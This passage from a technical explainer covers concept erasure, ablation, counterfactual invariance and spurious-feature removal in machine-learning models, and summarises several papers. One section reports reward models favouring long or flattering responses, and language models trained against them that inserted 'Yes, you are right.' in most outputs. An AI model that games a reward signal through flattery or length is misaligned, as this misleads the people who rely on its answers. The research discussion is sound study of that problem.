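Dropping prestige reduces accuracy somewhat but doesn't bias the model for or against well-connected applicants. Ablating or erasing it reduces accuracy twice as much and introduces a bias against well-connected applicants that the original model didn't have. If B were a protected attribute instead of family connections, ablating or erasing prestige to make the model fairer would have created discrimination. This ranking is the reverse of the one for a confounder, where dropping was the removal that left bias.

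### Erasing without the true label

The equivalence between erasing and controlling requires the overseer to regress out S itself. In practice that means having a label for the concept on every input, including new ones. *LEACE* has a variant for this situation, called oracle LEACE. Its formula is

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]),$$

where x is the activation vector, z is the concept label, $\Sigma_{xz}$ contains the covariances between them, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the inverse (or pseudoinverse) of the covariance matrix of z. *LEACE* proves that the result is the least-squares residual from regressing the activations on the label, shifted to keep their mean unchanged. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) applies the same idea to chest X-rays, with the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem as its justification. To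 process a new patient's X-ray, the method needs to know that patient's protected attributes.

Ordinary LEACE needs labels only to fit the eraser, which is then applied using the activations alone. Rearranging its formula shows that it regresses the activations on $\hat{z}$, the best linear prediction of the label from those activations. When the activations determine the label exactly, as in the first example, the prediction is perfect and the two versions give the same result.

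Oracle and ordinary LEACE give different results when the model measures the concept with noise. Suppose the model in the ratings example receives $R = S + \text{noise}$ instead of S, where the noise has variance one. Oracle LEACE still gives experience a weight of 1.0 after refitting. Ordinary LEACE leaves only one usable combination of the features, $A - 0.6R$, because every other combination correlates with S. This combination has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.64 with the rating, so the weight on experience falls to 0.64. Adding R to the regression as a control would have given 1.18. An activation-only eraser can thus miss the controlled coefficient by a wide margin even with unlimited data, and learning the direction from limited data adds further error.

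The oracle version carries a different risk, because it adds information about the label to the activations. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values and the eraser subtracts 0.6 from it for everyone in one group. The group averages may now match, but the decimals reveal which group each example belongs to. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns in a post on the method that it can backfire in this way. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label, since its output depends only on the activations. EleutherAI expects the oracle version to be most useful in frozen models, which can't learn to use the added information.

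He et al. tested the orthogonalisation method on the chest X-rays, subtracting the average difference between patients with and without a chest tube. Part of this difference comes from the collapsed lungs that the tubes treat, so the subtraction is too large for patients who share a diagnosis. Among these patients, a small neural network detected the tube better after the subtraction than before it. The chance that it ranked a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on which model produced the embeddings.

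Refitting also affects how much the choice of eraser matters. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that two linear erasers that remove the same directions give identical predictions if the final layer is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With regularisation or a frozen final layer, the predictions generally differ.

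In the ratings example, LEACE turns the pair (A, S) into $(A - 0.6S,\ 0)$, and the frozen weights then give the prediction $A - 0.6S$. A simpler eraser projects the pair onto the line perpendicular to the direction that correlates with S. The same frozen weights then give about $0.51(A - 0.6S)$, so experience loses almost half its influence. After an unpenalised refit, both erasers give $A - 0.6S$. The choice of eraser therefore matters for large language models, which usually stay frozen after an edit because refitting them takes a lot of compute.

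### The causal diagram and the network's wiring

The examples treat features as if they were the things they represent. A full analysis needs one diagram of the world, where experience, self-assurance and ratings affect each other, and another of the network, where the input determines the first layer's activations and each layer determines the next.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate synthetic texts from a causal diagram they wrote. In their diagram for job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience. To measure how gender affects a classifier, they change gender in the diagram, let the mediators change in response, have a language model rewrite the application, and compare the classifier's outputs. Ablating a gender feature inside the classifier, by contrast, leaves the education and experience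 in the application as they were, so it can't be used to measure how much gender affects the prediction through those mediators.

Toker and colleagues also tested whether erasing a concept with LEACE recovers the effects they had measured. The model's task was to diagnose a disease from a patient's description of symptoms. Erasure correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect in 46% of comparisons, about the same as guessing. The best method, which looks for a similar text in which the concept differs, was correct in 75%. Asking a language model to rewrite the text was correct in only 36%, so erasure was not the only method that performed poorly.

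A network's wiring can also differ from the causal order in the world. A network might compute its self-assurance feature partly from its experience feature, even if self-assurance comes first in people's lives. Ablating the self-assurance feature would then remove part of the influence of experience on the output. An overseer could be wrong about the causal diagram of the world, which determines how much weight experience should have, or about the wiring, which determines what an ablation changes.

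Ablation is an intervention on the network because it sets a feature to a fixed value regardless of what the earlier layers computed. Unlike controlling for a collider, it doesn't restrict the comparison to selected cases, so it creates no correlation between the collider's causes. In the employer prestige example, the model already had the harmful weight on family connections, and ablation removed the term that had been offsetting it.

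Setting a feature to zero can cause damage that dropping a variable from a regression does not. If the self-assurance feature had a mean of 4 instead of zero, zeroing it would lower every predicted rating by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ points. In a linear model, a new constant term would fix this. In a deep network, the later layers are nonlinear and may respond unpredictably to values that were rare in training. Zeroing a sparse autoencoder feature should cause less of this damage, because such features are already zero on most inputs.

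Replacing a feature with its mean avoids the overall shift but can still create combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose an applicant's experience is two standard deviations above average. If experience and self-assurance are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, applicants with that much experience have an average self-assurance of 1.2. Setting this applicant's self-assurance to its mean of zero puts them 1.5 standard deviations below those peers. With a correlation of 0.95, the gap would be about six standard deviations. Ablation is most likely to produce unfamiliar activations when the deleted feature is closely correlated with one that the overseer wants to keep.

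Erasing can have a similar problem. *LEACE* reports that in early experiments, which applied its erasure method at every layer of a language model, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. A perpendicular projection never caused this, because it can't lengthen a vector, but it damaged the models' performance more on average. The experiments therefore blended LEACE with the perpendicular projection whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance of the activations.

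## Why the causal direction between text and label decides what to erase

LEACE makes the average representation equal across groups in the whole dataset. An eraser could instead equalize the averages only among examples that share a label, and He and colleagues studied a constraint of this kind for their chest X-rays. The two approaches generally conflict when the unwanted attribute correlates with the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that the choice between them depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

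### Counterfactual invariance

Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the unwanted attribute. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f satisfies

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z', apart from exceptions with probability zero. For example, if sentiment shouldn't influence a prediction of how helpful a product review is, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should leave the prediction as it was.

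A dataset normally contains only one version of each review, so nobody can check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of invariance that ordinary data can reveal. They split the input into three parts:

- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that Z doesn't affect. If Z is sentiment, this might include the review's topic.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part with no causal link to the label, though Z may affect it.
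- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the shared part, which has causal links to both.

The argument uses only the causal relationships of these parts, so nobody has to locate the parts in the text. A predictor is invariant exactly when it depends on $X_Z^\perp$ alone. Ordinary training often produces a classifier that also uses $X_Y^\perp$, which is a proxy for Z and so helps predict any label that correlates with Z.

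### Text that causes labels and labels that cause text

Predicting helpfulness votes from a review's text is prediction in the causal direction, because readers vote after seeing the review and so the text causes the label. If Z is sentiment, the shared part could include the level of detail, because enthusiastic reviewers may write more and detailed reviews may earn more votes. Sentiment and votes can also correlate because of a common cause, such as the type of product. Book reviews might be more positive than other reviews, and book buyers might vote more generously.

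Predicting star ratings from film reviews is anti-causal, because reviewers form an opinion and then write a text that explains it, so the label causes the text. Suppose Z is the film's genre. The shared part of the text is now a collider, because rating and genre both affect it. If the comedian Adam Sandler appears in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, then among reviews that mention him, high ratings go with comedy. Selection can also create an association between genre and rating. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will seem to earn unusually high ratings.

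The causal direction between text and label depends on how people collected the labels as well as on the task. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of classifying the intent behind a text. The label causes the text if writers state their intent before writing, but the text causes the label if other people read the text and judge the intent. Researchers often merge datasets without considering this difference.

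### Which independence an invariant predictor must satisfy

The central result, Theorem 3.2, gives a testable condition for each kind of data. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant predictor |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text causes the label; Y and Z may have a common cause, but didn't affect which cases entered the data | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
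| The text causes the label; Y and Z may have affected which cases entered the data, but have no common cause, and their association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

Under marginal independence, $f(X) \perp Z$, predictions have the same distribution at every value of Z. Under conditional independence, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, this holds within each label. Fairness researchers call the first condition demographic parity and the second equalized odds. An association is purely spurious if the text adds no information about the label beyond that in Z and $X_Z^\perp$.

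The conditions follow from the rules for open and closed paths. Suppose a hidden variable U affects both Y and Z. If the label causes the text, the path $Z \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_Z^\perp$ is open, so even $X_Z^\perp$, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, correlates with Z. Controlling for Y closes the path. If the text causes the label, the path $Z \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \leftarrow X_Z^\perp$ is closed because Y is a collider, and controlling for Y would open it.

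Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that an invariant predictor is independent of Z given any valid adjustment set for the effect of Z on the prediction. The label is such a set for anti-causal data, so it is a good control there. For causal data with a common cause, the valid set is the empty set, and the label is a bad control.

Selection changes what to erase in causal data. Let $S$ indicate whether a case enters the dataset. Looking only at selected cases opens the path $X_Z^\perp \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z$ at $S$, and controlling for $Y$ closes it. But controlling for $Y$ would also open any path from $X_Z^\perp$ to $Z$ through $Y$ and the shared part, so the theorem requires a purely spurious association here.

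In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) found a case that requires a third condition. A bank may have repayment data only on its customers, and people's finances and protected group may both have influenced whether they became customers. Counterfactual invariance then corresponds to calibration, $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$, which means that people with the same prediction repay at the same rate in every group.

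### What the wrong condition costs

Suppose 70% of dramas and 30% of comedies in a dataset have positive ratings, and the rating can be predicted perfectly from the review. A perfect classifier satisfies conditional independence because its predictions don't vary with genre among reviews with the same rating. But it predicts "positive" more often for dramas, so it violates marginal independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains that any classifier satisfying marginal independence has an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' base rates on at least one group. In this example, the error rate is at least 20% for one of the genres, however informative the reviews are.

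The opposite mistake can remove all the useful information from a classifier's predictions. Suppose half of all product reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. All the book reviews are positive and all the others are negative. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A classifier that uses only detail is invariant to sentiment, and its predictions are independent of sentiment across the whole dataset. Among the helpful reviews, however, all the negative ones are detailed but only half of the positive ones are. The predictions therefore aren't independent of sentiment given the label, and this classifier can satisfy that condition only by giving every review the same prediction.

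These derivations are simplified, but they are relevant to practical erasers. *LEACE* proves that equal group averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the attribute, which is a linear version of marginal independence. He et al. point out that the constraints behind LEACE and similar methods ignore the task label. Such constraints suit causal data with a common cause. In a chest X-ray, by contrast, the disease affects the image, so the theory favours erasing information about the chest tube separately within each diagnosis.

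Developers often balance a dataset before training by resampling it to make Y and Z independent. This can change which condition is appropriate. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues proved in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) that balancing is harmless for simple anti-causal data, but for causal data it creates a dependence between $X_Z^\perp$ and Z. A marginal penalty that would have kept all the useful signal in the original data then removes some of it. On Amazon reviews, with the same penalty strength, models trained on balanced data were less accurate than models trained on the original data.

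### The experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty added to its usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, and the conditional penalty measures the same difference among examples with the same label. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Training with a penalty is closer to erasing and refitting than to ablation, since the whole model can adapt.

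The first test used reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating as the label Y. The researchers assigned each review a random Z and marked its value by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Y and Z matched 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes produced an exact counterfactual for every review. The data are anti-causal, so the conditional penalty should work better than the marginal one. It reduced the share of predictions that changed after the swap to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made the model much less accurate on ordinary reviews.

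A second test used real sentiment as Z, measured by the star rating. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful. To create an association with sentiment, the researchers required a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product belonged to the "Clothing" category. The researchers tested invariance by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment than a model with no penalty.

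The matching penalties also helped when the association changed. The unpenalized helpfulness classifier, trained on data where label and sentiment agreed 30% of the time, did worse than chance on test data where they agreed 80% of the time. In both tasks, models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy after the change, though they were modestly less accurate on data like the training set.

The last test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other, follow from it or do neither. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. They often used words such as "not" when writing contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty didn't improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same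 answer every time, so worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

### Independence without invariance

Satisfying the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance for individual texts, because the condition concerns only whole distributions. Suppose a classifier predicts "helpful" for positive reviews in the first person and for negative reviews in the third person. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are in the first person, the predictions are independent of sentiment. Yet changing only a review's sentiment would always change its prediction.

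Fawkes and Evans proved that this gap can be as large as possible, because no set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor would change its output if Z changed. They also showed that in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z doesn't affect, so if Z affects every input, only a constant predictor is invariant. This matters most for attributes such as gender or race, which can influence nearly everything in a person's record.

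Veitch and colleagues acknowledged that their conditions were necessary but not sufficient, and relied on experiments to show that enforcing them helps in practice. The suffix test is the most direct evidence for this because its counterfactuals were exact, whereas swapping adjectives from a list changes only part of a review's sentiment.

### Giving up the shared part

A perfectly invariant predictor can still be worse than one that uses Z. Veitch and colleagues proved that for anti-causal data, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data also does best among invariant predictors on new data, if only the spurious association between Y and Z has changed. For causal data they needed further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious. But a predictor that isn't invariant may beat the best invariant one on all of these datasets, because an invariant predictor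 can't use the shared part.

The proof uses a small example. Suppose the phrase "laughed throughout" appears in every review of a good comedy and nowhere else, and the reviews contain no other clue to the rating. Half the films are good and half are comedies. An invariant predictor can't use the phrase, because it would be absent if the film's genre were different, so its accuracy is 50%. Predicting "good" when the phrase appears and "bad" otherwise is right 65% of the time if rating and genre match in 30% of cases, and 90% of the time if they match in 80%. Using the phrase improves accuracy whenever some good films are comedies.

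Response length may be a practical example. A reward model is trained on people's choices between responses, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Reward models often favour long responses regardless of quality, so developers try to remove the influence of length. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that length can be a mediator and that preference data alone can't fully separate its spurious role from its legitimate one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a very strong penalty on length information nearly removed the bias but sharply reduced accuracy on a standard benchmark. Losing the information that length shares with quality could explain this drop, although an excessive penalty can also damage training in other ways.

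### Tests on reward models

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two penalties on reward models built from Llama-3 8B, a much larger model than BERT. Its causal diagram implies marginal independence, but the paper also tried a conditional penalty that treats preferred and rejected responses separately.

To test flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. They then trained language models against the reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. The better result from the conditional penalty contradicts what their diagram implies but fits Veitch and colleagues' theory, because the researchers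 inserted the phrase according to which response was preferred, so the label determined that part of the text.

They also trained sentiment classifiers on reviews filtered so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. These data are anti-causal too. The conditional penalty left less bias than the marginal one for eight of the nine concepts, as the theory suggests, but the effect on accuracy was inconsistent. The table shows average accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the concept.

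| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69% | 97% | 98% |
| Amazon | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| IMDB | 74% | 88% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues did not explain the reversal on IMDB. The causal direction is the same in all three datasets, so it can't account for the difference.

The demographic discrimination experiment used responses that people had read and then compared, so the text caused the label. The marginal penalty gave the lowest average discrimination score, 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model. This also fits the theory, but the gap between the penalties comes mostly from a single measure of gender bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adopted the marginal condition for reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* and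 reported better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

### When the causal diagram is incomplete

Invariant risk minimization avoids having to choose between the two conditions. It trains a classifier on several datasets, called environments, and penalizes it if its features would need different weights in each. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two causal tasks and one anti-causal task, creating the spurious association in three ways and reversing it in the test data. The method beat ordinary training on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set. It works only if the spurious association varies between environments, and the anti-causal result also depends on the proportion of each label staying the same.

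Veitch and colleagues described their diagrams as restrictive. The diagrams assume that Z and the part of the text it doesn't affect have no other common cause. If they do have one, either penalty may discard more information than necessary. The researchers also didn't know how to extend the method to more complex tasks such as question answering.

Schrouff and colleagues found that an additional unwanted attribute can make the conditional penalty harmful. They trained models to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few men are blond. The conditional penalty for gender reduced the difference in error rates between men and women from 0.243 to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 15%, with large variation between training runs. Ordinary training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 67%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the penalized model relied on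 another attribute correlated with hair colour.

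## How removing one cue can increase reliance on others

Schrouff and colleagues suspected that penalizing their blond-hair model for using gender had pushed it towards another unwanted cue. Other researchers have studied such shifts directly. Removing one cue sometimes raises the weights on the others. Even when those weights stay the same, the remaining cues can cause errors that the removed cue had been preventing.

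### Confounders that cancel out

Suppose conscientiousness and long-windedness are independent traits, and both make people write longer application letters. Conscientious people later earn higher performance ratings, long-winded people earn lower ones, and letter length has no effect of its own. All variables have unit variance. Length loads 0.5 on each trait, and the rating loads 0.6 on conscientiousness and −0.6 on long-windedness.

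A regression of ratings on length alone gives length a coefficient of $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0$, which is correct. Controlling for both traits also gives zero. If the regression includes conscientiousness but not long-windedness, a formula from Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times (-0.6)}{1 - 0.5^2} = \frac{-0.30}{0.75} = -0.4.$$

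The numerator is the bias from long-windedness, which nothing now cancels. Dividing it by 0.75 amplifies it, as Pearl described. Among equally conscientious applicants, those who write longer letters tend to be more long-winded, so the regression penalizes length.

By the omitted-variable formula, the weight on conscientiousness also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8. An overseer who dropped long-windedness from a model with all three features would therefore make it rely more on the other two. Length would have had a weight of zero if the overseer had instead dropped both traits or ablated long-windedness.

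Steiner and Kim show that controlling for one of two confounders can increase the absolute bias even when their biases don't cancel exactly. If the biases have opposite signs, it always does so when the remaining bias is more than half as large as the one removed. If they have the same sign, an increase is less likely. With a loading of 0.5, the remaining bias would have to be more than three times as large as the one removed.

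Measuring the remaining trait less accurately can help. If half the variance in the measure of conscientiousness were noise, the coefficient on length would be about −0.17 instead of −0.4, because the regression would remove only part of the bias that had been offsetting the other bias.

### Directions missing from the training data

These calculations assume unlimited data. Large models often have more parameters than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that in this case, dropping a feature can change a model's predictions even if the feature contains no extra information.

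In Khani and Liang's linear setup, y is the target, s is the spurious feature, and both are exact weighted sums of the core features z. The weights are $\theta^\star$ for y and $\beta^\star$ for s. With enough varied examples, a model could learn the target from z alone, and removing s would not reduce accuracy. With fewer examples than features, some directions of variation never appear in the training data. They assume that training picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models.

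In their simplest example, $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on each of $z_1$ and s, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2. The model with s implicitly gives $z_2$ a weight of α, and the model without s gives it a weight of 0. Dropping s therefore raises the error on new examples that vary in $z_2$ when α is between 0 and 4, and lowers it when α is below 0 or above 4.

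Removing the same feature can help one group and harm another. Let $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and let the only training example have $z_1 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. The model with $s$ again gives it a weight of 1, so its implied weights on the core features are 2, 2 and −2. Its weight on $z_2$ is correct but its weight on $z_3$ is off by 4, while the model without $s$ is off by 2 on both. Dropping $s$ thus raises the error for groups that vary mainly in $z_2$ and lowers it for groups that vary mainly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang's sentence about this example reverses the two groups.

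### The general condition

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 covers any number of features. Split the target's weights $\theta^\star$ into a part along the directions that the training examples span, $\theta_{\text{seen}}$, and a remainder along the unseen directions, $\theta_{\text{new}}$. Split $\beta^\star$ in the same way. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ describe how the core features vary in a test group. The model that uses s gives it the weight

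$$\hat{w} = \frac{\theta_{\text{seen}} \cdot \beta_{\text{seen}}}{1 + \beta_{\text{seen}} \cdot \beta_{\text{seen}}}.$$

Now define

$$a = \theta_{\text{new}}^\top \Sigma\, \beta_{\text{new}}, \qquad b = \beta_{\text{new}}^\top \Sigma\, \beta_{\text{new}}.$$

Dropping s raises the group's error exactly when $\hat{w}$ and a have the same sign and $|\hat{w}| < 2|a|/b$. This means the spurious feature must be related to the target in the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, and the model must not give it too much weight. In the two-feature example, $\hat{w} = 1$ and $2a/b = 4/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must again be between 0 and 4.

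Dropping a feature can increase error even when the feature depends on entirely different core features from the target. A small example that isn't in the paper shows this. Let $y = z_1 + z_3$ and $s = z_2 + z_4$, and train on one example with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. The smallest weights that fit it are 1/3 each on $z_1$, $z_2$ and $s$. For a new example with only $z_3 = z_4 = 1$, the correct answer is 1. The model with $s$ predicts 1/3 and the model without it predicts 0, so dropping $s$ increases the error. If $z_4$ is −1 instead, the model with $s$ predicts −1/3, and dropping $s$ reduces the error.

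Balancing the data so that s and y are independent doesn't settle the matter either. Let Z contain the core features of the training examples, let S and Y list their spurious features and targets, and let $K = ZZ^\top$. Then

$$\hat{w} = \frac{S^\top K^{-1} Y}{1 + S^\top K^{-1} S}.$$

Balancing can make $S^\top Y$ zero, but the core features also affect the weight $\hat{w}$ on s. For instance, s and y might mostly agree in sign when the core features are small. Fitting those examples without s requires large weights on the core features, so using s helps more there, and $\hat{w}$ is positive. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on s and y alone can guarantee that dropping s reduces the error.

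*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regularized regression, a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on data like the training set. It also extends this result to over-parameterized models.

### Earrings, digits and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested the idea on small neural networks and a text classifier. In one test, a network with 128 hidden units, trained on only 1,000 labelled examples, predicted from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The full model also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings. The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs.

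| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

This removal greatly improved worst-group accuracy but reduced accuracy for about two thirds of the photographs, so whether it made the model worse depends on the measure.

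In a second test, the model had to read the left digit in pairs of handwritten digits. The right digit was the same 90% of the time. Dropping the right digit's label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when the digits differed and fell from 96.6% to 94.8% when they matched.

The last test replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder in online comments. Overall accuracy in detecting toxic comments fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 percentage points on toxic comments and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. However, some of the labels were biased. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the model no longer reproducing the annotators' prejudice.

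### Removing one of two spurious features

When a model uses two spurious features, dropping one can increase the weight on the other. In Khani and Liang's worked case, $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, and the spurious features are $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The only training example again has $z_1 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. With both spurious features, the model assigns a weight of 2/3 to each of $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Without $s_2$, it assigns a weight of 1 to each of $z_1$ and $s_1$.

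The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, but the model with both spurious features implicitly uses −2, and the model with only $s_1$ uses −3. Dropping $s_2$ therefore makes predictions worse for groups that vary in $z_2$. Dropping both features would bring the weight to 0, which is closer to the correct value, so removing both cues works better for these groups than removing one, as with the two confounders. Groups that vary in $z_3$ benefit from dropping $s_2$ because the implied weight on $z_3$ changes from −2 to 0.

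The matching test on celebrity photographs found a much smaller effect. The paper's text, table headings and caption list different attributes for this test, but the researchers almost certainly kept earrings and dropped hair colour, because the results for the remaining attribute are identical to those of the earlier earrings model. They measured reliance on earrings by changing the earrings label to whichever value gave the worse prediction. This lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points when the model also had hair colour and by 16.8 points when it didn't. Removing hair colour also lowered ordinary accuracy for people wearing only earrings, from 37.0% to 33.3%.

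### What more data and self-training can recover

Changing a feature can't affect a model that doesn't receive it. Changing the earrings label lowered the accuracy of the model that used it from 83.5% to 66.7%, while the model without the label stayed at 82.5%. Khani and Liang prove that in their linear setup the model without the feature always does better on this worst-case test. The guarantee covers only the label. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the network could have learned to detect them.

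Dropping a feature also does less harm as the training data grow, because fewer directions remain unseen. Khani and Liang observed this with the pairs of digits.

Their remedy for scarce data is self-training. They train a model with the spurious feature and use it to label many unlabelled examples, then train a second model without the feature on both the original and the new labels. In the linear case, with enough unlabelled examples, the two models make the same predictions. The second model recovered the whole loss in overall accuracy on the digits, 0.7 of the 1.0 points on the photographs, and 0.6 of the 1.1 points on the comments.

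In self-training, a new model learns to reconstruct the effect of the spurious feature from the core features. This is useful when the feature may be missing or unreliable in new data. It is less useful for an overseer who wants the feature to stop influencing decisions, because in theory the new model reproduces every decision of the old one. In practice it did not fully do so. On the photographs, accuracy for people wearing only earrings was 58.7%, close to its level after the removal. For people wearing both lipstick and earrings, self-training recovered only 1.1 of the 10.9 points of accuracy lost in the removal.

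### Image models with several shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found larger shifts in image models. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting each car onto a background and adding a second object beside it. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each independently match the type of car 95% of the time.

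The researchers then trained models to ignore one or both of these shortcuts, using labels for the background, the object or both. These methods retrain the model rather than delete a feature from a finished one, so they are closest to dropping. One method subsamples the training images to break the correlation between the shortcut and the type of car. The table shows how many percentage points the resulting model's accuracy falls between images like the training set and images where a shortcut is misleading. Negative numbers mean accuracy rose.

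| Shortcut labels used | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Correcting for the object alone made the drop in accuracy from a misleading background almost four times as large. The same problem occurred with all four methods that Li and colleagues tested whenever they used labels for only one shortcut. But in all eight of those runs, the drop when both shortcuts were misleading became smaller. Using labels for both shortcuts largely avoided the problem, though with subsampling it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 97.6% to 71.1%.

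It is hard to find all of a model's shortcuts by examining it once, because it may learn them at different times. After one pass through the training images, the ordinary model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time. By the second pass, it relied less on the background and more on the object. A method called JTT retrains a model with extra emphasis on the images that an early version got wrong. When the early version came from the first pass, JTT reduced the drop in accuracy from misleading backgrounds but increased the drop from misleading objects. When it came from the second pass, the opposite happened.

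Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to the test images reduced a common model's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on altered textures or backgrounds seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points without such training and by 36 with either kind. This evidence is weak because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images.

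The paper's own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines their outputs according to which alteration a test image most resembles. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary images remained at 96.7%.

### Losing accidental support

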